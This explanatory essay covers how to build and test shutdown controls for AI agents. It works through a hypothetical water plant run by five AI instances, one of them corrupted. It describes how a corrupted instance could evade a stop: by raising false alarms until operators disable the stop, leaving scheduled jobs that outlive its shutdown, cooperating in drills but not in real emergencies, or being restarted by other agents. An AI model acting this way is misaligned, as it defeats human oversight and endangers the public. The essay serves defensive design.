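An AI agent is harder to switch off than a server because it can act through other systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. An instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools.

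| Layer | What it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Request to stop | Whatever the agent agrees to end | Everything, if the agent ignores the request |
| Ending the process | The agent's program on that machine | Other copies, programs it started, submitted jobs; a supervisor may also restart it |
| Withdrawing credentials and tool access | New actions through those accounts and tools | The agent itself, and jobs that other systems have accepted |
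| Isolating the network | Contact with other machines | The agent, equipment wired directly to its machine, and jobs elsewhere |
| Cutting power | Everything on that machine | Copies and jobs on other machines |

Jobs that an agent has already submitted still run after the agent is asked to stop or its process is ended, because another program now holds them. Suppose that in the morning E orders the plant's scheduling software to raise the dose at 14:00. The scheduler stores the order and carries it out through its own connection to the valve. A request to E does not reach the scheduler, and ending E's process leaves the order on the scheduler's list.

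Withdrawing E's credentials cancels the order only if the scheduler checks them again at 14:00. If it checked them only in the morning, the dose will rise even if E's machine has no power. The operators therefore have to cancel the jobs in the systems that hold them. This is easier if every job carries the name of the instance that submitted it. It is also safer if jobs lapse unless somebody renews them.

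In an emergency, the layers work best in a different order from the table:

1. Close the valve, without waiting for any instance.
2. Withdraw the instance's credentials and tool access, and cancel its jobs.
3. Isolate its machine from the network.
4. End its process and prevent it from restarting.
5. Cut the power if any earlier step fails or nobody can confirm that it worked.

Operators can start by sending the member a request to stop, but they should proceed with the other steps without waiting for a response. During routine maintenance, when a delay of a few minutes does no harm, they can wait and take the other steps only if the request fails.

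Isolating the machine before ending the process gives investigators a chance to save the contents of its memory, which a power cut would erase. A Pacemaker cluster can similarly wait a limited time for a crashed server to save its memory before cutting the power. Pacemaker's manual also suggests cutting disk and network access first, then cutting the power if either step fails.

Credentials that expire make the second step less dependent on a quick response. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents do not run forever. They work like a run permission, and something outside the agent must renew them.

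A plant that rents its models may not control every layer. If E runs in a provider's data centre, the plant can withdraw E's access and disconnect it, but only the provider can end the process or cut the power. The contract should state who may order the provider to do so and how quickly it must respond.

### Emergency-stop rules for machinery

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression.

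People must also be able to press the button without considering what will happen next, so the designer has to consider it in advance. For example, if a water plant needs to stop its coagulant and alkali in a particular order, the equipment has to follow that order automatically.

Once somebody triggers the stop, it must last until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may take effect before then. Releasing the button must not start the machine. A manual from the equipment maker ABB quotes the same principle from another standard, IEC 60204-1, under which a reset only permits a restart. If a machine had several buttons, the first edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) allowed no restart until someone had reset every pressed button.

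The first edition also required the stop to remove power from the parts that move the machine, for example by switching off a motor or blocking the fluid supply to a piston. This matters when a controller does not comply, because a valve without air pressure cannot open even if the controller commands it to.

Software designers can undermine these rules by treating the stop as one command among many. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* tells users of its safety controllers to give the emergency stop priority over all other commands and to process it in every cycle. Users can set the controller either to restart automatically after someone releases the button or to stay blocked, as it should at the water plant.

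ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, so an operator's stop button does not make up for a bad stop rule. But a stop that three members have voted for should have the same priority over the instances' commands as one that an operator triggers.

### Separate actuators

An *actuator* is a device, such as the mechanism that moves a valve, that turns a command into physical action. If the only actuator jams, neither votes nor buttons can stop the flow. The plant therefore needs at least two, each able to stop the flow on its own.

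Suppose each valve fails to close once in 100 attempts. Two valves in series both fail once in 10,000 attempts if their faults are independent. If 5% of the faults are shared, the probability is

(0.95 × 0.01)² + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00059,

or about once in 1,700 attempts. Combining a valve with a switch that cuts power to the dosing pump should leave fewer shared faults than two identical valves. If only 1% were shared, both would fail about once in 5,000 attempts.

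Redundancy that keeps equipment running makes a shutdown more likely to fail. Pacemaker's manual gives the example of a server with two power supplies, each connected to its own switch. Either supply can keep the server on, so both switches must be off at the same time. Turning them off and on one after the other would leave the server running. If each switch fails once in 100 attempts, the shutdown fails about once in 50. A water plant with two parallel dosing lines has the same problem, because closing one leaves the other open.

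Each actuator also has to work without the others. Chemical can siphon through a stopped pump if the tank stands high enough, and a pump that keeps running against a closed valve can burst the pipe. An anti-siphon valve prevents the first problem, and a pressure relief valve prevents the second.

### Products for stopping AI agents

Several companies began to sell controls of this kind in autumn 2026. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes the two parts of Nvidia's platform. The OpenShell program runs agents in isolated environments and limits their access to files and networks. Sentry monitors the agents from separate hardware, and can quarantine and stop one that tries to cross its software boundary. In one of Nvidia's designs, this hardware sits between the agent and its AI model.

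This arrangement is close to the principle behind fencing, because Sentry runs outside the software it watches. Cutting the connection to the model would also stop the model from choosing further steps, although jobs already submitted elsewhere could continue. NVIDIA (2026) claims Sentry contains threats within milliseconds. Sentry requires supported hardware, which a small water plant may not have.

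CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike's announcement says the switch can stop an AI agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines, and cut its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers these actions, and the system logs each one.

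CrowdStrike's announcement describes a product that stops agents at a gateway first and will "soon" stop them on the endpoint, meaning the computer where the agent runs. The promised ability to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs" is therefore not yet available. An endpoint control shares a machine with its target, so it needs a fallback outside that machine. CrowdStrike limits some of its other agent controls to supported agent types on managed computers.

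TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products. Straiker's product can suspend an agent, withdraw its access to tools and data, or take it offline. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. An automatic trigger acts faster than an administrator, but it depends on a reliable score, since an inaccurate one can stop agents needlessly. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them.

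In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that operators with a shutdown control still have to decide when to use it. He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. The July incident at OpenAI supports him, because about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and a switch for a single agent would have achieved little.

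Better records make it easier to tell which agent to stop. IT Brew reports advice to keep an inventory of agents, give each one its own identity, and send its requests through a gateway that can detect unusual behaviour. CrowdStrike markets Falcon Guardian, which includes the kill switch, partly as a way to see what agents are doing. But a record of E's actions may not show whether they were wrong.

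Parnes's objection is weaker at the water plant, because the operators can close the valve without knowing which instance is at fault. They can use the concentration sensors and the stop votes to decide when to close it. If they still can't identify the faulty instance afterwards, they can remove all five from control. This makes the interruption longer, but a plant can accept that more easily than a company whose daily work depends on hundreds of agents.

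### Closing the valve while E commands it open

At the water plant, air pressure holds the dosing valve open against a spring. The instances send their commands to a positioner, which sets how much air reaches the valve. A separate solenoid valve, used to stop the plant, sits on the air line between the positioner and the dosing valve, and an electric coil keeps it in its normal position. When the coil loses power, the solenoid valve blocks air from the positioner and releases the air holding the dosing valve open. The spring then closes the dosing valve, whatever command E sends to the positioner.

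The coil's circuit runs through three switches in series. The valve controller opens one when it has three stop votes or too few valid approvals. A relay opens another when two of the three concentration sensors pass their limit. The operator's button opens the third. The controller, relay and button each have a second switch in the pump's power circuit, so any of them also turns off the pump. The instances can send votes and approvals to the controller, but they cannot change its program or operate these switches.

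The following cases show what happens if E commands the valve fully open throughout.

| Event | What the equipment does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three stop votes reach the controller | The coil and the pump lose power | The valve closes and the flow stops |
| The dosing valve jams half open | The pump still loses power | The flow stops |
| The controller freezes with its switches closed | The sensors' relay or the operator's button opens the circuits | The valve closes and the flow stops |
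| The operator releases the button | A latch keeps both circuits open | The flow stays stopped |

Even with the latch, E's old command may still be waiting at the positioner when the operators restore power to the coil, in which case the valve would open fully at once. The restart procedure should therefore set the positioner to zero first, and the positioner should accept only commands that an approved instance sends after the restart.

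## Limiting needless stops and controlling restart

The latch in the last example holds the valve closed whether the alarm was true or false. Once no member can veto a stop, faulty and hostile members also need fewer votes to close the valve with a false alarm. The plant has to keep needless stops rare and short without giving any member its veto back.

### What needless stops cost

While the dosing valve is closed, the water plant must supply the town from storage, and its staff look for a fault that doesn't exist. If the storage runs low, the staff may restart before they finish looking.

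Ye warns that the greater danger is operators bypassing a stop they no longer trust. Suppose E votes to stop every day under a 2-of-5 rule, which causes about 14 needless stops a year. If the operators switch off the stop function for a day after each one, the plant is unprotected for 3.8% of the year. By comparison, the rule itself misses only 0.05% of emergencies when all five instances are honest. E could exploit this by deliberately raising false alarms until the operators disable the stop, then ordering an overdose.

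IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for shutdown systems, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless stops. Ye finds that engineers often neglect this figure because they focus on failures on demand. The calculation should include shared faults. If 5% of faults are shared, Ye's formula lowers the calculated average time between needless stops in Kenexis's 2-of-3 example from 13,000 years to about 490.

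### A shuttle engine that stopped on false readings

Stopping can also be dangerous. On 29 July 1985, the space shuttle Challenger lost one of its three main engines on the way to orbit during flight STS-51-F. Each engine had two sensors that measured the temperature at its fuel pump. If the temperature passed a limit, the engine's computer shut it down to prevent an explosion.

NASA's *Limits to inhibit* (1985) explains how both sensors on engine 1 failed. The computer rejected one sensor's bad reading. The other sensor's reading drifted up until it was high enough to signal overheating but not high enough for the computer to reject it as unreasonable, so the computer stopped the engine. Other measurements were normal, including the position of a valve that should have moved if the pump was running hot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last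 Month*, the sensors' faults had been known for two years, and NASA was about to introduce a replacement.

Ignoring the first sensor was reasonable, but it left a single sensor able to stop the engine. Any design that removes faulty members has to specify how many of the remaining members must vote for a shutdown to trigger it.

The flight controllers then had to decide whether the computers could stop the other two engines:

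| Time after launch | Event | Automatic shutdown of engines 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min 43 s | Engine 1 stops | The system switches it off |
| About 7 min | Challenger could now reach Europe on one engine | Controllers switch it back on |
| About 8 min 13 s | A sensor on engine 3 gives a high reading, just after the last point at which Challenger could lose another engine and still drop its fuel tank safely | Controllers switch it off again |
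| 9 min 42 s | The engines cut off and Challenger reaches space | No longer needed |

The last decision followed a call by Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines. Popular retellings may overstate what would have happened without it. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether engine 3 would have shut down. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) states that the engine's other sensor stayed within its limits. Brian Perry, who monitored the trajectory, said Challenger always had an acceptable place to land and the problem was where the tank would fall. Holloway still thought the call could have saved the shuttle.

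Switching off an automatic shutdown is a veto, and NASA describes the one on Challenger as a gamble. If the pump had overheated, a person would have had to notice as quickly as a computer. But the controllers had information that the engine's computer lacked, including how dangerous a second shutdown would be at that moment, and they restored the protection while the shuttle could safely lose another engine. A water plant may need a similar override for maintenance. Only the operators should be able to use it, it should expire after a set time, and it should disable only one of the routes to the valve.

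### The unilateralist's curse

Under a 1-of-n rule, the member most inclined to stop decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse the general problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take an action on their own, and each does so if it seems worthwhile. Some will overestimate its value, and one such mistake is enough to make the action happen. It therefore happens too often, even if everyone means well and nobody is biased.

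In their model, each agent's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If p is the probability that one agent wrongly judges the action worthwhile, the probability that at least one of N agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose closing the valve has a value of −1, so it would be a mistake, and the instances' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each instance then has a 16% chance of voting to close the valve. With five instances, the chance of a needless stop is 58% under a 1-of-5 rule, 18% under a 2-of-5 rule and 3% under a 3-of-5 rule. With ten instances and a 1-of-10 rule, it is 82%.

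Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies to vetoes, because the mathematics is the same when any one agent can block an action that needs everybody's agreement. If closing the valve has a value of +1, a 5-of-5 rule fails to close it 58% of the time. The argument against letting one member stop the plant therefore applies equally to letting one member keep it running.

The best rule depends on how much needless stops and missed dangers cost and how often each can occur. If the instances are judging a doubtful reading, and each has a 16% chance of being wrong whether or not the danger is real, requiring two votes to stop is better than requiring three when β, the earlier ratio that weighs needless stops against missed dangers, is below 0.19. Requiring one vote is better than requiring two only when β is below 0.0067. With the plant's earlier costs, β is about 0.1 if one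 doubtful reading in 100 is a real emergency, so requiring two votes is best. Requiring one vote becomes best when more than about 13% of doubtful readings are real emergencies. The curse is therefore a good argument against a 1-of-n stop where most alarms are false and stopping is expensive, but a weak one where alarms are usually right or a missed danger would be catastrophic.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies that include taking a majority vote and requiring each agent to have stronger evidence before it acts alone. In one version of their model with four agents, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 1 instead of 0. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But a designer should not combine the two remedies without recalculating. If a shutdown requires three votes and each instance also holds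 back because it might be mistaken, the plant applies the same caution twice and misses more emergencies.

The model also assumes that every member wants the best outcome. Under a 1-of-5 rule, a corrupted E can stop the plant at any time, even when it has judged the situation correctly.

A different objection is that people who act alone are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and they discuss whistleblowers as an example. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Similarly, one instance at the plant might notice the wrong chemical in the tank while the others see nothing unusual. Its vote should at least raise an alarm in the control room, even if it cannot close the valve.

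### Few votes to stop, more to restart

A plant can use a low threshold for stopping and a higher one for restarting. Let r be the number of members that must approve a restart. If k honest members still want the plant stopped, at most n − k others can approve, so a restart over their objection is impossible if

r ≥ n − k + 1.

To prevent f corrupted members from blocking every restart, the rule also needs

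r ≤ n − f.

For a 2-of-5 stop rule with one corrupted member, both conditions give r = 4.

E can still exploit the difference between the two votes needed to stop the plant and the four needed to restart it. After one honest instance raises a false alarm, E can add the second vote and then withhold its approval for a restart. All four honest instances must then agree, so if one of them is offline, the plant stays closed. The operators therefore need the power to remove E from the vote and restart without it. E can also supply the fourth approval when three honest instances wrongly report that the danger has passed. Approval should therefore only permit the operators to reset the latch themselves, after they have checked the concentration with a meter that the instances do not control.

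Blockchain platforms offer some practical experience with emergency pauses because they publish their rules. These platforms hold users' money in *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain, and a pause can stop an attacker who has found a flaw in one. Lido is a platform that earns rewards on its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a design in which committees can pause the contracts assigned to them, but the mechanism they use cannot resume any contract. A corrupted committee can therefore interrupt the service but cannot use the same power to restart a contract that others have paused.

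### Pauses that expire

Lido's pauses also end automatically. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes an earlier design, GateSeal, in which any three of six committee members could pause withdrawals for 11 days. According to Lido's *GateSeal*, the contract stores the time it will resume instead of an on/off setting, so nobody can prevent the restart by failing to order it.

The pause lasts long enough for Lido's token holders, who govern the platform by voting, to respond. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* sets its length at twice their reaction time plus one day. The reaction time is five days, three for the main vote and two for objections, so the pause lasts 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 days. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argues that a false alarm would do limited harm, because it would delay only withdrawals and only for a limited time.

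An attacker can wait out a pause that expires automatically. If a corrupted member delays the repair until then, the system resumes with the flaw still in it. Lido accepts this risk because an endless pause would also harm its users, who could not withdraw their money. At the water plant, an expiring stop would reopen the valve while the overdose setting might still be in place. It would also break the machinery rule that a stop lasts until a person resets it. When the time limit passes, the plant should call in more senior staff or switch to the simple backup controller, and keep the AI instances disconnected.

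### Limits on members that raise false alarms

GateSeal also let the committee pause contracts only once, after which its power to pause expired. An attacker could exploit such a limit by provoking the committee into using its only pause on a minor incident. The limit could also cause trouble without an attacker. Four Pillars gives the example of a committee that pauses two of eight contracts and then cannot pause the other six when it later finds that they are also in danger.

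CircuitBreaker applies the limit to each contract separately. According to a proposal text published by Goverland, a committee that pauses one contract loses its power over that contract until a vote restores it, but can still pause the others in its charge. This fixes the problem with the six contracts, though a committee could still waste its pause on each one.

The new design also takes away a committee's power to pause if the committee stops sending a regular "heartbeat". Silence therefore removes a way to stop the platform, whereas under a run permission it brings a stop closer. An attacker who blocked the heartbeats for long enough could disable the pause before exploiting a flaw. Lido's rule makes sense as a way to remove abandoned committees, but a plant that copied it would need an alarm well before the power to pause lapsed.

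Lido's experience says little about how these rules perform under attack. The proposal for *CircuitBreaker* records three years of GateSeal without a single use.

MakerDAO, the platform behind the digital currency Dai, discouraged false alarms by making shutdowns expensive to trigger. In its original emergency shutdown, holders of its governance token could force a stop by depositing enough tokens in a contract that never returned them. The shutdown was final, and Dai holders could then claim a share of the assets that backed the currency. The expense could not deter an attacker who expected to gain more than the tokens were worth, and it might have made honest holders hesitate in a real emergency. The AI instances at the water plant have no money to lose, so the operators would have to use another penalty.

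A rule could suspend an instance's vote after three false alarms in a month. If E voted to stop every day, it would lose its vote on the third day. But if E votes to stop only when an honest instance raises a false alarm, it casts about 14 false votes a year under a 2-of-5 rule, or roughly one a month, and usually stays below the limit. Honest instances could lose their votes too. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the four is suspended within a year.

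E could increase that chance by feeding A and B false readings. If both were suspended and the rule still required three votes, E would have a veto again. The plant should therefore lower k when it suspends members, and the operators should decide each suspension after checking what caused the alarms. A suspended instance can still send warnings to the control room.

### Staged stops

Stopping in stages makes a false alarm less disruptive because the first response is mild. At the water plant, one vote could alert the operators and cap the dose, and a second could close the valve.

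E could keep the cap in place by voting every day to stop, which might leave the water under-treated. The cap should therefore be a dose that is safe for ordinary water, and the operators should be able to lift it. E might also tell the operators that the cap has solved the problem. That message should not delay closing the valve, which must depend only on the votes and the sensors.

Lido requires more votes to extend a pause indefinitely than to start a short one. According to Goverland's *LIP-28*, the six GateSeal signers can extend an existing pause indefinitely only if five of them agree and a governance dispute is under way. The higher threshold makes sense because an indefinite pause does more harm, and the short pause gives the signers time to consult. However, two corrupted signers can block the extension by refusing, and the contract then resumes on schedule.

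### Balancer's expired power to pause

Attackers stole from Balancer, an exchange where users trade through shared pools of digital currencies, on 3 November 2025. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that they exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* puts the loss at about $128.6 million, of which people working for or alongside Balancer recovered about $28 million.

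Balancer said it had paused every pool it could, but that many were too old to pause, according to FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025). *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal on the exchange's forum, supports this. It explains that Balancer's pools traditionally had a six-month "pause window", counted from the launch of the software that created them, after which nobody could pause them. The window for the version then in use had already expired. The proposal also states that the power to pause would have prevented all the losses in an earlier hack.

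The proposal introduced a new version of the pools with a four-year window, so the 2025 attack allows a rough comparison of the two designs. According to ForkLog's report of the developers' findings, the main losses were in version 5 pools, whose window had expired, while an automatic monitoring system paused the version 6 pools before attackers could take most of their funds. The comparison does not show how much a longer window would have saved, because the versions may have differed in other ways and a pause helps only if it is triggered in time.

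Balancer had kept the window short because a power to pause can be misused. The proposal warns that someone might coerce those who hold this power into shutting down trading for a long time. In the new version, a pause lasts at most six months, but while the window is open, the holders can reset that limit by lifting the pause and imposing it again in a single transaction. A corrupted holder could therefore keep a pool paused for years.

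Lido and Balancer both put time limits on pauses, after which the service resumes, but Balancer's losses came from a time limit on the *power* to pause. When that power expires, the service keeps running and nothing looks different until somebody tries to stop it. The water plant could make the same mistake with the keys its instances use to sign stop votes. If the keys expired after a year and nobody renewed them, the valve controller would reject every stop vote as invalid. The controller should warn the operators weeks before a key expires, and close the valve if too few valid keys remain to reach the threshold.

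## Testing that the shutdown works

A shutdown function is idle almost all the time, so an expired key, a dead battery or a jammed valve has no visible effect until someone needs to stop the plant. Redundancy can hide a fault even longer, because a group with one broken member may still stop the plant, and people then assume that every member works.

### Two control pods on the Deepwater Horizon

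On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose through the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, should have sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) examines the preventer's automatic backup, the "deadman" system. If the rig's power, communication and hydraulic lines all failed, this system was designed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. Either of two control pods, one blue and one yellow, could trigger it. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four should have been enough to close the ram.

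Both pods had hidden faults. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably gave a false signal that the rig's power had failed. The pod started monitoring the hydraulic pressure and drained the battery it needed for the shutdown. In the yellow pod, a critical valve had two coils so that either could open it if the other failed. Faulty wiring made the coils work against each other, so the valve stayed shut when both had power.

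The Chemical Safety Board concludes that the yellow pod probably worked anyway because of another fault. One of its small batteries had failed in the cold water, so only one coil received power and opened the valve unopposed. The ram closed, but the drill pipe had buckled off-centre, so the blades punctured it without sealing the well. A different ram had stopped the flow a few minutes earlier, but puncturing the pipe let it resume. Other investigations reached different conclusions about when the ram closed, and the Board does not rule all of them out.

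At the time, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required anyone to test the deadman system. According to Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills*, the companies tested the preventer as a whole, and testing its safety systems individually would probably have revealed the faulty wiring and the dead battery.

After the accident, investigators triggered the yellow pod's deadman sequence three times, and the ram closed every time. The first closure came late, probably because the valve could not open until the weak battery died. A tester who recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have missed this fault. Testing each coil separately would have missed it too, because the valve opened reliably with either coil alone and the fault appeared only when both had power.

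The voltage also looked normal until investigators connected the battery to equipment that drew a realistic current. The manufacturer's factory test would have revealed the wiring faults, so either they arose later or somebody skipped the test.

Better tests of the pods might not have prevented the spill, because the ram could not cut an off-centre pipe. It could not even reliably cut the thicker pipe the rig had used in all its earlier operations. A shutdown test therefore has to include the final device, under the conditions expected in an emergency.

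### Seven tests for the water plant

At the water plant, the valve controller stops the flow when it has three stop votes or when it has fewer than three valid approvals. During the tests, the operators supply the town from storage and run plain water through the dosing line, so a failed stop harms nobody. A separate recorder, which the instances cannot change, logs the flow, the pump's current and network messages.

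| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | Supply two stop votes and two approvals, then give one instance a reading over the limit | The flow stops within 6 seconds of the instance sending its stop vote |
| Each combination of votes | Send the controller every combination of stop votes, approvals and silence | The flow stops whenever there are fewer than three approvals, and otherwise continues |
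| One member silent | Unplug each instance in turn | The flow continues while the other four approve, and stops when two of them vote to stop |
| One member lying | Replace an instance with a program that reports good health, sends contradictory votes and reuses old ones | The flow stops when three honest instances vote to stop, and continues when none does |
| Coordinator or network lost | Switch off the instance that coordinates the dose during a vote; separately, cut the whole network | Without the coordinator, three stop votes still stop the flow within 6 seconds; without the network, it stops within 16 seconds |
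| A member that acknowledges and continues | Replace an instance with a program that replies "stopped", keeps ordering the valve open and leaves a job with the scheduler | The flow stays at zero after the job was due, the member's machine draws no current, and other systems log no activity from its account |
| The whole group under load | Simulate an overdose while all five instances and the network are at their busiest, on mains power and then on backup power | The flow stops within 60 seconds of the start of the overdose |

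The time limits matter because one safeguard can hide the failure of another. With a network delay of half a second and a valve that takes 5 seconds to close, a stop vote from A that arrives should stop the flow in less than 6 seconds. If the vote gets lost, A's last approval still expires, and the valve closes after about 16 seconds. A tester who didn't time the shutdown would conclude that A's vote had worked.

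Each of the five members can vote to stop, approve or stay silent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The valve should close in 192 of them and stay open in 51. Running them all on the real valve would wear it out, so testers can measure the controller's output for most combinations and use the valve for a sample. The tests need to include the 51 combinations in which the valve should stay open, because a controller that always ordered a stop would pass every test that only checked whether the valve closed.

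Testing in this order makes faults easier to trace. If the first test fails, the fault is in one instance or its connection, whereas a failure under full load could have many causes. But the simple tests cannot replace the later ones, as the two coils on the Deepwater Horizon showed.

The sensors' relay and the operator's button need their own tests with the controller disabled. The testers should also close the valve while the pump is running, and stop the pump while the valve is open, to check that each can stop the flow on its own.

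The test has failed if the control room's screen shows that dosing has stopped but the flow meter still shows flow. It has also failed if the flow stops but the screen still shows dosing, because operators who see that in an emergency may take the wrong action.

Testing can create a hidden fault if somebody leaves a cable unplugged or a simulated approval in place. A second person should check that everything is back to normal, and the operators should then stop the flow once more before they resume dosing.

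### How often to test

Testing a device twice as often halves its probability of failure on demand, because a hidden fault then lasts half as long on average. For a 1-of-2 pair, it cuts the probability to a quarter, because the probability is proportional to the square of the time between tests. In Kenexis's example, testing every six months instead of every year lowers the probability from 0.033 to 0.016 for a single device and from 0.0014 to 0.0004 for a pair.

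Shared faults reduce this advantage. If 5% of faults disable both devices, the pair's figure falls from 0.0029 to 0.0011, a reduction of about 60% instead of 75%.

Testing the two devices half a test interval apart, instead of on the same day, lowers the pair's average probability of failure from independent faults by 37.5%, from (λT)²/3 to 5(λT)²/24. Staggering the tests also makes a technician less likely to repeat the same mistake on both devices before anyone notices it.

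These calculations assume that a test finds every fault. Suppose it finds 90%, and the remaining 10% stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. With yearly tests, the single device then has an average probability of failure of

0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.063.

The second term is large because the faults that the test misses last ten times as long as those it finds. Testing every six months lowers the total only to 0.048. A test that also found the missed faults would lower it to 0.033 without being run more often.

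Very frequent tests can even make the plant less safe if it keeps dosing while its shutdown function is out of service. If each test takes τ hours, the function is unavailable for about

λT/2 + τ/T

of the time. This is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). With 7.5 faults per million hours and a four-hour test, the best interval is about 1,030 hours, or six weeks. The limit disappears if the plant stops dosing during tests or another shutdown route stays in service.

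### What a series of successful drills can show

Drills can also help estimate how often the whole shutdown fails. If it failed in 1% of emergencies, the probability of n successful drills in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 drills without a failure, the operators can claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate that the operators can rule out at 95% confidence |
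|---|---|
| 12 | 22% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A year of monthly drills therefore provides little evidence about the reliability of a system that should almost never fail. Weekly drills would take nearly six years to support the 1% claim, and the count should start again whenever the operators change a model or the equipment. If one drill fails, supporting the same claim requires 473 drills in total.

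Running 299 drills in one afternoon would not reveal a battery that runs down over several months. The drills also have to resemble real emergencies. In the earlier example, each instance missed 5% of ordinary emergencies and 55% of unusual ones. A 3-of-5 group of these instances has about a 70% chance of passing 300 ordinary drills without a failure, but it would fail to stop the plant in 59% of unusual emergencies.

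The statistics are even less useful against an adversary. They are valid only if a drill and an emergency have the same chance of failure, but a corrupted member can cooperate in every drill and refuse only in an emergency. Suppose E recognises 99.9% of drills and withholds its vote whenever it believes an emergency is real. It has a 74% chance of passing all 300 drills, yet the plant could not count on its vote in a real emergency.

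AI models may be able to behave differently during a test without an attacker's help. Financial Express cites a Computerworld report on research in which some AI systems seemed to behave differently when they knew they were being monitored. Unannounced drills make a test harder to recognise, especially if the testers put a concentrated sample into the sensor instead of sending the instances a simulated reading. However, the operators cannot be sure that an instance hasn't recognised the test.

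The tests with a lying member avoid this problem because they don't depend on how E behaves. The substitute program deliberately tries to defeat the stop, which has to work anyway. But the program tries only the tricks its programmer thought of, so the plant should also pay outside security testers to look for others. Drill statistics are best used only for the valves, wiring and networks, because these can't detect whether a shutdown is a drill.

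### Stand-down drills for AI agents

Homeland Security News Wire published a proposal for testing AI agents before an organisation gives them access to its systems. In a "stand-down drill", the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. Organisations would run drills while the agents are working as a team. The proposal is aimed especially at national security and critical infrastructure.

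The two checks can give different results. An agent may obey the order while its passwords still work, so it could resume at any time. Another may have lost its access while a job it submitted earlier is still running elsewhere. At the water plant, the testers would try to log in with E's credentials and would search the scheduler and other systems for anything still running in E's name.

The proposal is too ambitious in aiming to be sure that agents will obey, because an adversarial agent may obey in a drill and disobey later. Checking that an agent has lost access provides stronger evidence that the shutdown works, because an agent without working credentials or connections can do little even if it tries to continue.

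Testing one agent at a time would miss anything the other agents do for it. Another agent could restart E, give it a password or take over its task. The proposal cites the July incident at OpenAI as an example, and the Stuttgart and Oxford experiments also support this point.

The five instances can be stopped in 31 combinations, from a single instance to all five. Testing every combination after each update may be impractical. A reasonable minimum is to stop each instance while the other four are working, then each group of instances that share a model, then all five together. The testers should watch the instances still running as closely as those they have stopped.

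### What laws and proposals require

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, studies how often harmful AI systems are stopped. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them. In 972 of those, or about 80%, the system was not stopped. A technical cut-off built into the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241, while companies, regulators and courts were responsible for most of the remaining stops.

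In 340 of the 972 incidents that make up the 80%, a stop was available and nobody used it, although Financial Express reports the 80% as having no usable stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126.

In the cases more relevant to a water plant, however, the gap was usually technical. This was true of 30 of the 35 cases where the missing stop involved an agentic system, meaning one that acts over several steps with little supervision, and 51 of the 64 cases involving physical harm.

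These figures are rough. The database leaves out many dangers that somebody stopped quietly, and the two models' classifications of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents. Perez counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which raises the legal share. The results for agentic systems rest on few cases and on the least reliable classifications.

The 340 unused stops are a reason to include people in the drills. *The Law of Stop* describes how a man fell and got caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. At the water plant, a drill should start with an unexplained reading on the screen and measure how long the operators take to press their button.

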